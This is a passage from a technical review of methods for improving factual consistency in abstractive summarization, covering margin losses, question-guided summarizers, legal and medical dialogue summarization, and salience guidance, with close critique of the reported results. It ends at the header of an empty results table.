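The table gives three reference words with invented probabilities. The last column shows how strongly the loss pushes the summarizer's probability up. This is the negative of the loss's slope with respect to that probability, with the language model held fixed.

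| Reference word | Summarizer | Language model | Margin | Loss | Upward push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineers | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| of | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Norfolk | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.60 | 1.59 |

Like the ordinary summary loss, the margin loss makes every reference word more likely, including words the article doesn't support. In these examples it has the strongest effect on "Norfolk", because the language model has learned where the bridge is and gives the word a high probability, while the summarizer gives it a low one because the article doesn't indicate the location. When the margin is between about −0.5 and 0.5, its fifth power is so small that the language model has little effect, and the loss is close to (1 − P_t)/2.

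Miao, Meng and colleagues devised this loss in *Prevent the Language Model from being Overconfident in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) and noticed that negative margins often indicate bad training data. In one example, a Chinese sentence about twins with different personalities is paired with an English question about how a mother kept the peace between two men. They therefore ignored any training pair in which more than 30% or 40% of the target words, depending on the language, had a negative margin. Chen and colleagues describe no such filter, and it would probably miss "Norfolk" because a single unsupported name is a small part of a sentence.

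Miao and colleagues gave the margin loss a weight λ of 5 or 8. The formulas for FES include no loss weights, so it is hard to know how much each of its four losses contributed to training.

FES reduces the share of summary words with a negative margin from BART's 15.8% to 13.5%, and raises the average margin from 0.22 to 0.33. Chen and colleagues conclude that they have largely solved the language model's overconfidence, but most of the negative margins remain. FES is also trained to increase the margin, so a better margin shows only that the training had its intended effect.

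### Higher scores, and mostly ties between human judgements

FES uses BART on CNN/DailyMail and PEGASUS on XSum. The table also includes SimCLS, which generates several summaries and selects one with a trained scorer.

| Dataset and model | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | FactCC | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail: BART | 44.66 | 88.36 | 51.11 | 31.93 |
| CNN/DailyMail: SimCLS | 46.67 | 88.78 | 53.21 | 33.83 |
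| CNN/DailyMail: FES | 46.91 | 89.54 | 55.23 | 35.50 |
| XSum: PEGASUS | 47.21 | 91.25 | 20.69 | 22.63 |
| XSum: SimCLS | 47.61 | 91.28 | 20.80 | 22.97 |
| XSum: FES | 47.77 | 92.05 | 22.34 | 25.83 |

BART's near-perfect consistency rating in *SummEval*, on the same dataset, suggests that FactCC marks many correct summaries as inconsistent, so a FactCC score of 51 doesn't mean that half of BART's summaries are faithful. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) consider individual factuality measures unreliable, so they train on the combined verdict of several and discard cases where the measures strongly disagree.

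Chen and colleagues also had two fluent English speakers compare summaries of 100 randomly chosen articles with those of the underlying model. These are the results for factual consistency:

| Comparison | Worse | Tied | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLS against BART, CNN/DailyMail | 7% | 85% | 8% |
| FES against BART, CNN/DailyMail | 7% | 81% | 12% |
| SimCLS against PEGASUS, XSum | 8% | 79% | 13% |
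| FES against PEGASUS, XSum | 6% | 78% | 16% |

FES wins more often than it loses on both datasets, but about four in five comparisons are ties. If each percentage point represents one article, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the 12 to 7 on CNN/DailyMail about one time in three, and one at least as uneven as the 16 to 6 on XSum about one time in twenty. The XSum result is therefore reasonably good evidence of an improvement, but the CNN/DailyMail result is weak evidence. Against BART, the judges saw a clearer gain in informativeness, with FES winning 22% of comparisons and losing 6%.

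### How much the question task contributes

Chen and colleagues removed parts of FES one at a time on CNN/DailyMail. Removing the question task also removes the alignment loss, which leaves BART with entity inputs and the margin loss.

| Version | ROUGE-1 | FactCC | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 44.66 | 51.11 | 31.93 |
| FES without the question task | 44.95 | 54.18 | 34.90 |
| FES with random questions | 45.50 | 54.47 | 34.78 |
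| FES without the margin loss | 46.23 | 54.60 | 34.93 |
| FES without the alignment loss | 46.53 | 54.85 | 35.22 |
| Full FES | 46.91 | 55.23 | 35.50 |

FES scores 4.12 points higher than BART on FactCC, and 3.07 points of that gain remain without the question task, so most of the measured gain in factual consistency doesn't come from answering questions. The question task accounts for most of the gain in ROUGE-1, where only 0.29 of the 2.25 points remain without it. The task mainly made the summaries more like the references, as one would expect from questions chosen for their overlap with the references.

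The margin loss doesn't explain the rest either, because removing it lowers the FactCC score by only 0.63 points. Both reduced versions keep the entity inputs, which may account for much of the gain. Alternatively, the question task and the margin loss may correct many of the same errors, so that either one can produce most of the gain alone. A version with the entity inputs but without the question task or the margin loss would help distinguish these explanations, but Chen and colleagues don't report one.

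Chen and colleagues train a version of FES with random questions to test whether any practice in reading comprehension helps. They conclude that it does because this version scores far higher than BART, but it also has the entity inputs and the margin loss. It scores 0.29 points higher on FactCC and 0.12 lower on QuestEval than the version with those two additions and no questions. Replacing the random questions with ones about key facts raises FactCC by a further 0.76 points and QuestEval by 0.72. The benefit seems to come more from learning what is important than from answering questions.

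### Oracle questions and a shared scorer

When Chen and colleagues also gave FES oracle questions at test time, FactCC rose from 55.23 to 59.25 and ROUGE-1 from 46.91 to 50.50. They take this as evidence that better questions would improve the summaries further. But the oracle questions are the ones whose answers overlap most with the reference summary, so they reveal some of its content, which accounts for part of the rise in ROUGE.

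The rise in FactCC is more informative, because that measure doesn't use the reference. It suggests that a model makes fewer detectable errors when the facts to cover are specified. Still, 59.25 is a ceiling that assumes a perfect prediction of what a human editor would include. In tests with 6 to 14 oracle pairs, ROUGE stopped improving at about eight, so adding more questions doesn't bring the model closer to that ceiling.

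The QuestEval scores raise a different problem, since the same software supplies FES's questions. The measure has two parts. Precision takes questions from the summary S and checks whether the article D gives the same answers. Recall takes questions from the article and checks whether the summary answers them:

$$\mathrm{Prec}=\frac{1}{|Q_G(S)|}\sum_{(q,r)\in Q_G(S)}F1\big(Q_A(D,q),r\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Rec}=\frac{\sum_{(q,r)\in Q_G(D)}W(q,D)\,\big(1-Q_A(\epsilon\mid S,q)\big)}{\sum_{(q,r)\in Q_G(D)}W(q,D)}$$

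Here Q_G(·) is the set of question-answer pairs generated from a text, Q_A is the answering model, F1 measures the overlap between two answers, and ε means "unanswerable". The weight W estimates how important a question is. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2·Prec·Rec/(Prec + Rec).

The questions in the recall part come from the same generator and article as the questions FES receives while writing. Their weights are also similar to FES's own selection, because the model behind W learned which questions human summaries answer. FES therefore has a list of questions its summary is likely to be scored on, which BART and PEGASUS lack.

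Recall doesn't measure whether the answers are right, either. The false summary in which Tidewell finds the cracks answers who found them, so it can receive full credit. On BART summaries of XSum articles, precision alone correlated at 0.33 with human judgements of correctness, and recall alone at 0.14. FES's largest relative gain on XSum is in QuestEval, the measure closest to its training. But on CNN/DailyMail, most of the QuestEval gain remains without the question task, so shared questions can't be the main explanation there.

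### A correct answer beside an invented name

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a baseline summary of a football match credits "Clint Green" with putting QPR ahead. According to the article, the defender Clint Hill equalized. One of FES's questions is who scored the equalizer. The FES summary names Hill and gives the right score.

Another example is less successful than its presentation suggests. A baseline summary describes a goal by Real Sociedad's Gonzalo Castro as the winner, although Deportivo scored again afterwards. The FES summary avoids that error but says a late header gave Deportivo the lead. In the quoted passage, Sociedad was ahead before Deportivo came back, so the header seems only to have levelled the match.

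Chen and colleagues present one case as a failure. An article describes a report by the American broadcaster NPR on unrest in Baltimore, and the question asks which two groups were in tension. FES's summary gives the right answer, African Americans and Asians, but opens with "Ruben Navarrette:", as if quoting him. The baseline summary has the same opening. The name isn't in the article but occurs in the training data.

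The question task can't prevent this error, because all its answers come from the article and none of its questions concern a name missing from it. The margin loss doesn't help if training references open with the same name, because this loss makes that opening more likely. Chen and colleagues suggest editing the finished summary instead.

### Questions as a plan for the summary

In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022) trained the decoder to write a plan of questions and answers before the summary, much like the entity chains described earlier. A plan entry such as "Who found the cracks? Engineers" gives both the name and its role. Unlike FES's questions, the questions in the training plans come from the reference summary, so a plan can include "Norfolk".

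The experiments compare several fine-tuned versions of LongT5, an encoder-decoder for long inputs. One version writes the whole plan of questions and answers and then the summary. Another plans and writes one sentence at a time. The multi-task version writes only a list of answers before the summary and learns to write the matching questions as a separate task. The table gives ROUGE scores and the percentage of summary sentences that an entailment model judged to follow from the source. The datasets contain openings of Wikipedia articles, written from web pages, and summaries of television episodes, written from transcripts.

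| Model | Wikipedia, ROUGE | Wikipedia, entailed | Television, ROUGE | Television, entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 41.00 | 56.11 | 31.22 | 8.40 |
| Whole plan first | 39.78 | 60.56 | 28.22 | 8.53 |
| Multi-task | 42.34 | 52.09 | 31.88 | 9.57 |
| Sentence by sentence | 39.53 | 64.37 | 29.86 | 20.84 |
| Sentence by sentence, edited plan | 38.80 | 66.56 | 28.10 | 24.12 |

The multi-task version had the highest ROUGE on both datasets, but on Wikipedia fewer of its sentences followed from the source than those of the model with no plan. In one television summary, it wrote that an investigation "leads to Jackpot's pretzels as the killer", although Jackpot's is a restaurant. The decoder had the name in its list of answers, but not the question that would have shown its role.

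Planning each sentence with full questions gave the best entailment scores. Removing question-answer pairs whose questions couldn't be answered from the source raised them further but lowered ROUGE. Part of the advantage on television episodes may come from simpler sentences. The entailment model checks long transcripts in pieces, so a sentence that combines distant scenes is hard to confirm. Limiting each sentence to one unedited question raised the score from 20.84 to 24.80. Human judges rated the summaries' general quality and agreement with the plans, but not their faithfulness to the source.

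A related method trains a model to ask and answer questions during pre-training. In *Socratic Pretraining*, Pagnoni, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) report that this makes summaries more faithful to users' queries. Such summaries better address what the user asked for, but the source may not support them.

### Rewarding large language models for useful summaries

Researchers working with large language models have returned to using rewards. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) trains one model to summarize a record of past answers and rewards it when a second model, given only the summary, predicts answers correctly. *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (2025) has language models review a summary against quiz questions. The instructions say that the summary must contain at least 90% of the key facts needed to answer them and, as a separate condition,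 must be free of hallucination.

Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) explain in *MaxIM* that a separate condition may be necessary because a summarizer rewarded only for helping a reader answer correctly can invent plausible text that points to the right answer. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to read scientific papers in pieces while updating a summary of at most 500 tokens. A second model then answered multiple-choice questions from the summary alone, scoring 1 point for a right answer, −1/3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

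In addition to this score, one reward measures how much the summary raises the probability of the correct answers. Another measures how much the source raises the probability of the summary itself. For a summary z, with H as the previous summary and the newly read text, the second reward is

$$r_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_i\big[\log q(z_i\mid z_{<i},H)-\log q(z_i\mid z_{<i})\big]$$

where q is a model trained to estimate these probabilities. Like FES's margin, this compares predictions made with and without the source, but it applies to words that the summarizer has written, whereas the margin loss applies to words in a human reference. If the summarizer invents "Norfolk", the source makes the word no more likely, and the reward for it is zero or negative.

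On the papers, the full method scored 66.4% on the questions, compared with 51.5% without this reward. Jeong and colleagues also tested it on conversations, where the summary tracked a user's goals and preferences. Adding the reward there reduced the share of claims that GPT-4.1 judged false or distorted from 6.5% to 4.3%. On the papers, where such claims were already rare, the share rose from 0.6% to 1.1%.

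## Predicting which facts a court record should contain

An unsupported detail in a reference summary is a flaw in the training data for news summarization, but a court record may include one for a good reason. A judge who writes up the facts of a case relies on contracts and bank statements as well as on what people said at the trial. A summarizer that receives only the transcript doesn't have the information in those documents, but it might still learn to predict which facts the record needs and which of them the transcript lacks.

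Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Dialogue Inspectional Summarization with Factual Inconsistency Awareness*, trained a summarizer for Chinese private-loan trials with two auxiliary tasks. The source is the transcript of the court debate, and the reference summary is the fact-finding section of the judge's verdict. The first task is to predict which of 12 factual aspects the summary should cover, such as the agreed interest rate, the delivery of the money or the borrower's repayments. The second is to predict which of 14 more specific items matter to the case but are missing from the dialogue. These include the loan's start date, the monthly interest rate and the outstanding principal.

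### Facts that nobody states in court

*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) defines legal facts as those the judge determines after both sides have presented and challenged the evidence, so they are more than a shorter version of what the parties said. In one of the paper's cases, a tenant submitted evidence of having moved out on May 31, 2023, but the judge found that the tenant was still there on July 7 and owed rent for June. Defendants submitted their own evidence in 58.9% of the 657 civil cases collected for the paper, so disputes like this are common.

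The loan records also include facts from documents and settle points on which the parties disagreed. In one trial that Gan and colleagues cite, the judge dates the loan to February 21, 2013, but the printed excerpt from the transcript gives no start date. Ordinary training still makes the model more likely to produce that date, as it did with "Norfolk" in the bridge example. Removing such details from the references would train the model to write incomplete records. Gan and colleagues keep them and have the model list the missing items beside its summary. A judge or clerk who sees "Loan Start Date" on the list knows what to look up in the evidence, and the model doesn't have to generate an unsupported date.

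Legal experts labelled 45,531 cases for the two tasks, with an agreement of 0.9, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Gan and colleagues then removed records that followed a fixed template, which left 27,432 cases for training, 1,524 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The average record covers 5.4 of the 12 aspects, and the average dialogue lacks 2.2 of the 14 items. A classifier that never flagged a missing item would therefore be right about 84% of the time. Gan and colleagues report no accuracy for either task, so it is unclear how far an editor could trust the list.

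In the paper's opening example, the model flags the monthly interest rate as missing. Its summary does omit the rate, but the plaintiff had stated it in court as "three cents" a month, which the judge's record gives as 3%. The flag is therefore wrong as a prediction about the dialogue, and it would lead an editor to search the evidence for something already in the transcript.

### Two classifiers that read the decoder

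Gan and colleagues tested the tasks on two summarizers, an LSTM without pre-training and PEGASUS. The LSTM encodes each utterance together with the speaker's role (judge, plaintiff or defendant), then encodes the sequence of utterances, and its decoder can copy words from the transcript. PEGASUS receives all the utterances joined into one text.

The aspect classifier works on the decoder's states, the vectors from which the model predicts each word of the summary:

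1. A small encoder turns the description of each aspect i, such as "Delivery", into a vector.
2. An attention step compares that vector with the decoder's state s_t at every step t and assigns weights α_it, which sum to one over the summary.
3. The model takes the weighted average of the states for each aspect, then averages the results over all K = 12 aspects to get one vector, sᵃ.
4. A three-layer network F_a turns sᵃ into 12 probabilities, one per aspect.

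In symbols, with σ for the function that maps a score to a probability,

$$s^a=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_{it}\,s_t,\qquad y^a=\sigma\big(F_a(s^a)\big)$$

The classifier for missing items compares sᵃ with a vector d for the whole dialogue, since a missing fact is a difference between what the record needs and what the dialogue contains:

$$y^m=\sigma\big(F_d(d)\,W_m\,F_s(s^a)+b_m\big)$$

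F_d and F_s are linear layers, and W_m and b_m are trained weights. Both tasks use binary cross-entropy, which penalizes a label according to how little probability the model gave to the right answer. The total loss is

$$L=L_{\text{sum}}+\lambda_a L_{\text{aspect}}+\lambda_m L_{\text{missing}}$$

For the LSTM, λ_a is 0.5 and λ_m is 0.35. For PEGASUS, both are 0.1.

During training, the decoder predicts each word from the preceding words of the judge's record, so the classifiers receive states that already reflect the text the aspect labels describe. Recognizing that a sentence about a bank transfer concerns delivery is easier than working out from a trial that the record needs such a sentence. On a new case, the classifiers receive the states behind the model's own summary. If that summary omits delivery, the states may contain little sign that it belonged there. The predicted aspects may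 therefore be more useful for describing what the summary contains than for finding what it left out.

### Small gains on PEGASUS

The table gives the results on the test cases. DAH, which also encodes the dialogue in levels, is the strongest earlier summarizer in the comparison that doesn't use pre-training.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAH | 45.55 | 23.63 | 40.86 | 83.01 |
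| LSTM, missing-item task only | 47.56 | 27.28 | 38.09 | 83.04 |
| LSTM, aspect task only | 48.53 | 28.09 | 39.24 | 83.32 |
| LSTM, both tasks | 49.02 | 28.67 | 39.78 | 83.32 |
| PEGASUS | 54.96 | 34.94 | 49.94 | 86.54 |
| PEGASUS, both tasks | 55.64 | 35.50 | 50.16 | 86.73 |

The aspect task helps the LSTM more than the missing-item task does. Removing the aspect task lowers ROUGE-1 by 1.5 points, while removing the missing-item task lowers it by 0.5 and leaves BERTScore unchanged. Gan and colleagues don't report the LSTM with neither task, so the combined effect is unknown. They report PEGASUS only with both tasks or with neither. Together the tasks add 0.68 points of ROUGE-1, less than the aspect task alone adds to the LSTM. (The section on pre-training discusses why such gains shrink.) Replacing the LSTM with plain PEGASUS adds 5.9 points.

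Five annotators with training in legal documents also scored the summaries of 100 test cases from 1 to 5:

| Summary | Logical completeness | Factual consistency | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple LSTM with attention | 2.32 | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| DAH | 3.18 | 2.65 | 4.45 |
| LSTM, both tasks | 3.60 | 3.33 | 4.50 |
| PEGASUS | 3.91 | 3.84 | 4.68 |
| PEGASUS, both tasks | 3.99 | 3.93 | 4.72 |
| Judge's record | 4.70 | 4.25 | 4.88 |

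The simple LSTM's results show that the automatic scores are a poor measure of factual consistency. Its BERTScore of 81.64 is less than two points below that of the LSTM trained with both tasks, but its factual consistency score is close to the lowest possible.

The comparison between the two PEGASUS models is the cleanest, because Gan and colleagues fine-tuned both with the same settings. Factual consistency rose from 3.84 to 3.93. If every annotator rated every case, that is a total gain of 45 points across 500 ratings, and they report no significance test. The scale is also hard to interpret. The judge's own record scored only 4.25, probably because the annotators marked it down for facts that don't appear in the transcript. A summary could therefore lose points for matching the judge's record, or gain them for leaving out something the record needs.

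### What the 18.1% figure counts

Gan and colleagues also analyzed the errors in their model's summaries. They attribute 25.5% of the errors to a failure to distinguish between several facts in a long, informal dialogue, 18.1% to wrong predictions on the auxiliary tasks, and 14.6% to facts that require reasoning, such as adding up payments. They list no cause for the remaining 41.8%.

The 18.1% is a share of errors, not of summaries. If 100 summaries contained 40 errors, about seven of them would fall into this group. Gan and colleagues don't report the number of errors, so the share of summaries affected is unknown.

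Their explanation is that a false aspect "can mislead to false facts". The model's design makes this doubtful, at least when it summarizes a new case. The classifiers average over the decoder's states from every step, so they can't produce labels until the summary is finished, and the labels aren't fed back to the decoder. A wrong label therefore can't cause an error in that summary.

Wrong labels and wrong sentences more plausibly share a cause. Suppose a defendant denies having guaranteed a loan, but the decoder's states represent the guarantee as established. The decoder will write that the defendant guaranteed the loan, and the classifier, which uses the same states, may mark guarantee liability as an aspect to cover. The wrong label and the wrong sentence then occur together, although neither caused the other. Training on the auxiliary task could also have made such faulty states more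 common, which would be a real harm. Counting the errors that accompany wrong labels can't separate these possibilities, so the next section describes experiments that change a prediction and check whether the summary changes.

### An invented date and a disputed guarantee

Gan and colleagues print translated excerpts from two trials, with amounts in dollars. The auxiliary tasks work best in the first trial, and their value is most doubtful in the second. The first concerns a loan of $40,000. Plain PEGASUS dates the loan to December 31, 2013, although the excerpt gives no start date and the judge gives a different one. It also writes that the defendants paid nothing, when the borrower had paid interest until December 2014. With the auxiliary tasks, PEGASUS gets the interest payments right, leaves out the start date and lists it as missing.

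The labels don't closely match the text, however. Gan and colleagues mark two of the five predicted aspects as wrong, including the repayment period, yet the summary's sentence about the repayment period agrees with the judge's record. The model predicts delivery correctly, but the summary omits how the lender handed over the money. The summary also describes a guarantee, which isn't among the predicted aspects.

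The guarantee was also the main dispute in the trial. The second defendant told the court, "I didn't sign my name", and claimed only to have introduced the two parties. The summaries from both versions of PEGASUS nevertheless state as fact that this defendant signed as guarantor. The judge reached the same conclusion, so the sentence counts as correct against the reference. But the excerpt doesn't establish whether the defendant signed, and the loan note wasn't in the model's input. The model may simply have learned that the second defendant in loan cases is usually a guarantor. The same pattern would produce a serious error in a case where the judge found otherwise, and neither auxiliary task has a label for "disputed".

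### The right topics with the wrong figures

In the second trial, the lender claimed to have lent $190,000 but had withheld the first month's interest. Gan and colleagues present this trial as a success for the aspect task. All six aspects the model predicts are correct, including delivery and repayment behaviour. Its summary covers those two aspects, while plain PEGASUS omits them. The table compares the details.

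| Detail | Transcript | Plain PEGASUS | PEGASUS with both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount delivered | $184,700 | not mentioned | $188,000 |
| Interest withheld | $5,700 | not mentioned | $7,200 |
| Interest paid until | end of March 2014 | not mentioned | March 31, 2013 |

All three added details are wrong. The two amounts add up to $195,200, which is more than the loan. The transcript's own figures are also off, but only by $400. Plain PEGASUS gives the loan period as one month, where the judge's record gives a year, and the version with auxiliary tasks corrects this mistake. But the plain summary only leaves out the payments, while the other would lead a reader to believe that the borrower stopped paying a year earlier than he did.

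The example suggests that training a model to cover a topic can lead it to include wrong details, though Gan and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. The aspect label records only whether the summary should discuss delivery. Once the decoder's states show that a sentence is about delivery, the aspect loss is equally low for $184,700 and $188,000. Only the summary loss distinguishes the two amounts, one token at a time. A sentence about delivery needs an amount, and this transcript contains several: $190,000, $184,700, $5,700, $74,100 and $115,900. A model that has learned to write the sentence but can't reliably pick the right amount will produce an intrinsic error where a less thorough model would have omitted the sentence. This fits the largest group in the error analysis, in which the model confuses one fact with another.

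One trial can't establish how often this happens. But across the 100 rated cases, average ratings for factual consistency rose slightly along with those for completeness, so any extra wrong details didn't outweigh the improvements. A direct test would count the wrong figures per covered aspect, with and without the auxiliary tasks. Without that count, a rise in coverage is weak evidence of faithfulness, particularly in a court record, where a wrong payment date can matter more than a missing one.

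### Predicting facts in order to predict judgments

A closely related experiment suggests how well a model can recognize such facts. In *Legal Judgment Prediction with Multi-Stage Case Representation Learning*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used 70,482 private-loan trials to predict whether the court would support each of the plaintiff's claims. Their auxiliary task was to predict ten facts, among them whether a loan existed and whether a couple shared the debt. The model's average F1 score on these facts was 85.6 when it read the court debate and 93.0 when it read the judge's written account. For repayment behaviour, the scores were 76.4 and 87.5. Ma and colleagues trace 12% of the errors they examined to facts that nobody discussed in the debate and that may have appeared only in the evidence.

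Unlike Gan and colleagues, they pass the predicted facts on to the main task. The model multiplies its vector for each fact by the fact's predicted probability, then uses the results when it judges a claim. They also tested a version that only trains on the facts and doesn't pass them on:

| Use of the facts | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 73.6 |
| Supervision only | 84.9 | 74.6 |
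| Predictions passed on | 86.5 | 74.8 |

Micro-F1 here is effectively the share of claims classified correctly, and macro-F1 weights each possible outcome (supported, partly supported or rejected) equally. Supervision alone mainly helped with the rarer outcomes, and most of the gain in overall accuracy came from passing the predictions on. When predictions are passed on, mistakes in the predicted facts can also affect the judgment. When Ma and colleagues corrected these facts by hand, the judgments improved significantly.

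They also had six judges or law students decide cases with the model's help and six decide without it. The model highlighted relevant passages, presented facts with a probability above 0.7 as certain, and marked those between 0.45 and 0.55 as uncertain. The group with the model made better decisions and became faster over time. This is the closest available evidence that flags help legal professionals, although the highlighting may account for some of the benefit. Gan and colleagues didn't test their own flags with users.

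In Liu and colleagues' experiments, language models from 2024 or earlier predicted the legal facts from the evidence, then used those facts to predict the judgment. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 50.3% to 54.7% when only the plaintiff had offered evidence, but lowered it from 50.9% to 49.4% when both sides had. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved in both situations, while a small model specialized in law got worse in both. Predicted facts seem riskiest when the parties disagree, which is also when a court most needs the facts to be correct.

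### Medical labels that say yes or no

Medicine has the same gap between conversation and record. *Challenges of developing a digital scribe to reduce clinical documentation burden* notes that doctors' records include things they observed or concluded but never said aloud. Labels that name only a topic also cause the same difficulty in medicine. In an example from *FaMeSumm* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a patient asks whether tests can detect pneumoconiosis, a lung disease, in its latent period. The doctor answers that they can't, but a baseline model writes in its summary that they can. A label for "pneumoconiosis" would be correct for both statements.

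FaMeSumm therefore adds a loss for the words around a medical term as well as for the term itself. Let b count how often each vocabulary token occurs in the reference as part of a medical term, as one of the two tokens before it, or as a negative word such as "not". With p as the model's average score for each token over the whole summary, the loss is

$$L_{\text{term}}=-\,b\cdot p$$

This makes "not" more likely, but because the loss is averaged over the summary, it doesn't specify where "not" should go. The loss also makes every medical term in the reference more likely, including terms that aren't in the source. A second loss counteracts this by training the model to tell faithful summaries from altered ones, and it treats any reference with a medical term missing from the source as an unfaithful example.

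Doctors judged how faithfully mT5, a multilingual encoder-decoder, summarized 100 Chinese patient-doctor dialogues. At least two of three doctors considered 82 of the plain model's summaries faithful, compared with 84 with the term loss and 89 with both losses. Although both losses together gave the most summaries judged faithful, coverage of the reference's medical concepts, averaged over three training runs, was highest with the term loss alone (39.3, against 38.6 with both). On 100 health questions, all three doctors accepted 54 of the plain PEGASUS model's summaries and 66 with the two losses, but only 60 if the training treated every reference as faithful.

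Nair, Schumacher and Kannan (2023), in *Generating medically-accurate summaries of patient-provider dialogue*, handle negation more directly. A large language model first lists the medical entities in a conversation and whether the patient affirmed each one, then writes the summary. In their human evaluation, this did better than writing the summary in a single step. Merely directing attention to the right words is less promising. In *Dr. Summarize* (2020), a model's attention to medical concepts rose by 5%, but its scores did not consistently improve.

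Another design has a model write the patient's main concern and the doctor's impression along with the overall summary. Saha, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) report in *Two eyes, Two views, and finally, One summary!* that this raised ROUGE-1 from 58.6 to 60.9. They got a higher ROUGE-1 when the decoder produced the extra outputs than when the encoder did (60.9 against 59.7), but a slightly lower ROUGE-2. None of their reported scores measures whether the dialogue supports the summary.

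### Predictions that change the input

Some systems use a prediction about the dialogue to change the summarizer's input. *Increasing faithfulness in human-human dialog summarization with Spoken Language Understanding tasks* (Akani, Favre and colleagues, 2024) studies calls to the Paris transport authority. A classifier predicts the type of call, such as a request for an itinerary, and BARThez receives this label with the transcript. The label is wrong for about 19% of calls. Adding it raised the share of summaries that matched the correct call type from 76% to 79%, a gain of six summaries across the 200 test calls, but did not change how well names in the summaries matched the reference.

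Akani and colleagues gained slightly more by generating several summaries and choosing the one with the fewest names that do not appear in the transcript. This raised the match with the reference's names from 0.43 to 0.46 and the call-type figure to 81%. A second classifier, only 80% accurate, judged the call types. Akani and colleagues say that people still need to check whether the chosen summaries are more faithful.

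A prediction can also decide which utterances to keep. *Counseling Summarization using Mental Health Knowledge Guided Utterance Filtering* (Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard depression questionnaire to help select parts of a therapy session. *Where does it hurt?* (2025) uses a classifier of doctors' intentions to remove small talk, or to keep only utterances about a physical examination when the model writes that part of the note. The filter improved BART's notes on examinations by 72%, compared with 15% for a newer decoder-only language model. A filter's mistakes are harder to correct than those of a supervision-only task, because the summarizer can't recover a removed utterance.

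### Checklists for language models

Large language models can be given a list of expected facts in their instructions, without auxiliary training. *Gavel* (2026) gives models 26 items to cover when they summarize a legal case, much like Gan and colleagues' 12 aspects. It also tells them to omit anything that isn't in the documents and not to speculate. The aspect task has no equivalent to this second instruction. Such an instruction might have prevented the invented loan date, but it wouldn't help a model choose between $184,700 and $188,000.

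Newer tools for human editors compare the finished summary with facts extracted from the source. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a prototype in which a language model extracts key facts from a deposition, each with its page and line numbers. The prototype then marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary. An editor can check these marks against the cited lines, which isn't possible with a bare label such as "Monthly Interest Rate". However, because the facts come from the transcript, the prototype can't identify information found only in the evidence, as Gan and colleagues' missing-item task is meant to do.

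Finding omissions is difficult for current models too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes language models that check clinical notes but overlook what the notes leave out. The best prompt in its exploratory tests has the model list the important facts in the consultation, look for each one in the note, and separately check every statement in the note against the transcript. The two checks catch different errors. In the $190,000 loan case, the first would find the topics of delivery and repayment in the summary, but only the second would find the wrong figures.

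That second check must use the right source. *JYVA at BeTraC* (2026), which is about writing medical notes from recorded consultations, counts a claim or number as unsupported if the dialogue and the doctor's reference note contain too little evidence for it. Its examples are a diagnosis that appears in neither and an invented blood pressure reading. If support from the reference note alone is enough, a model that correctly guesses a diagnosis nobody mentioned in the consultation passes the check, just as PEGASUS got credit for the disputed guarantee.

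## How a wrong prediction reaches the summary

The 18.1% of errors linked to wrong labels in the loan summaries may have several causes. An auxiliary task could do harm in three ways:

- Wrong training labels change the weights that the auxiliary task shares with the summarizer, which can affect the summary of any new article.
- The decoder receives a wrong prediction about a new article and writes a sentence to match it.
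- The prediction is right about the topic, and the model covers that topic but gets the details wrong, as with the payments in the $190,000 loan.

It is also possible that the model misread the article and made both mistakes for that reason. Changing one thing at a time helps to tell these explanations apart:

| Source of the error | Effect of correcting the prediction for a new article | Effect of correcting the training labels |
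|---|---|---|
| Wrong training labels | Error usually remains | Error becomes rarer |
| Wrong prediction given to the decoder | Error disappears | Error becomes rarer if predictions improve |
| Right topic, wrong details | No wrong prediction to correct | Error remains |
| Misreading of the article | Error remains | Error remains |

When the topic label is correct but the summary gets the details wrong, an experimenter can delete the label and generate the summary again. If the new summary omits the topic along with the error, such as a wrong payment date, the label caused the model to write about a subject it couldn't summarize accurately. A supervision-only task has no label to delete, so the equivalent test is to train a second model without the task and compare the two models' summaries.

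### Giving sentence salience to the decoder

Wang, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Salience Allocation as Guidance for Abstractive Summarization*, measured separately what a task adds as supervision and what its predictions add. Their model, SEASON, is a version of BART that predicts how much each sentence of an article matters to the summary. The gold labels come from ROUGE-L overlap between each sentence and the reference summary. The top 15% of sentences get the highest label, the bottom 50% get the lowest, and the rest fall in between. The model works in four steps:

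1. A marker in front of each sentence gives the encoder a place to build a vector for the whole sentence.
2. A linear classifier turns that vector into probabilities for the three degrees of salience.
3. The model looks up a trained vector for the predicted degree and adds it to the key of every token in the sentence.
4. Cross-attention matches the decoder's queries against these altered keys, but averages the original values.

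With h for the encoder's vectors and ζ for the salience vectors, the keys and values are

$$K=h+\zeta,\qquad V=h$$

A salience prediction therefore changes how the decoder distributes its attention over the source article, but not the article's content. In the bridge article, a wrong prediction could shift attention from the sentence about the engineers to the one about Tidewell, and the summary might then contain an omission or an intrinsic error. The prediction could not supply the word "Norfolk", whereas an entity chain can.

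These are the results on the CNN/DailyMail test set:

| Version | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
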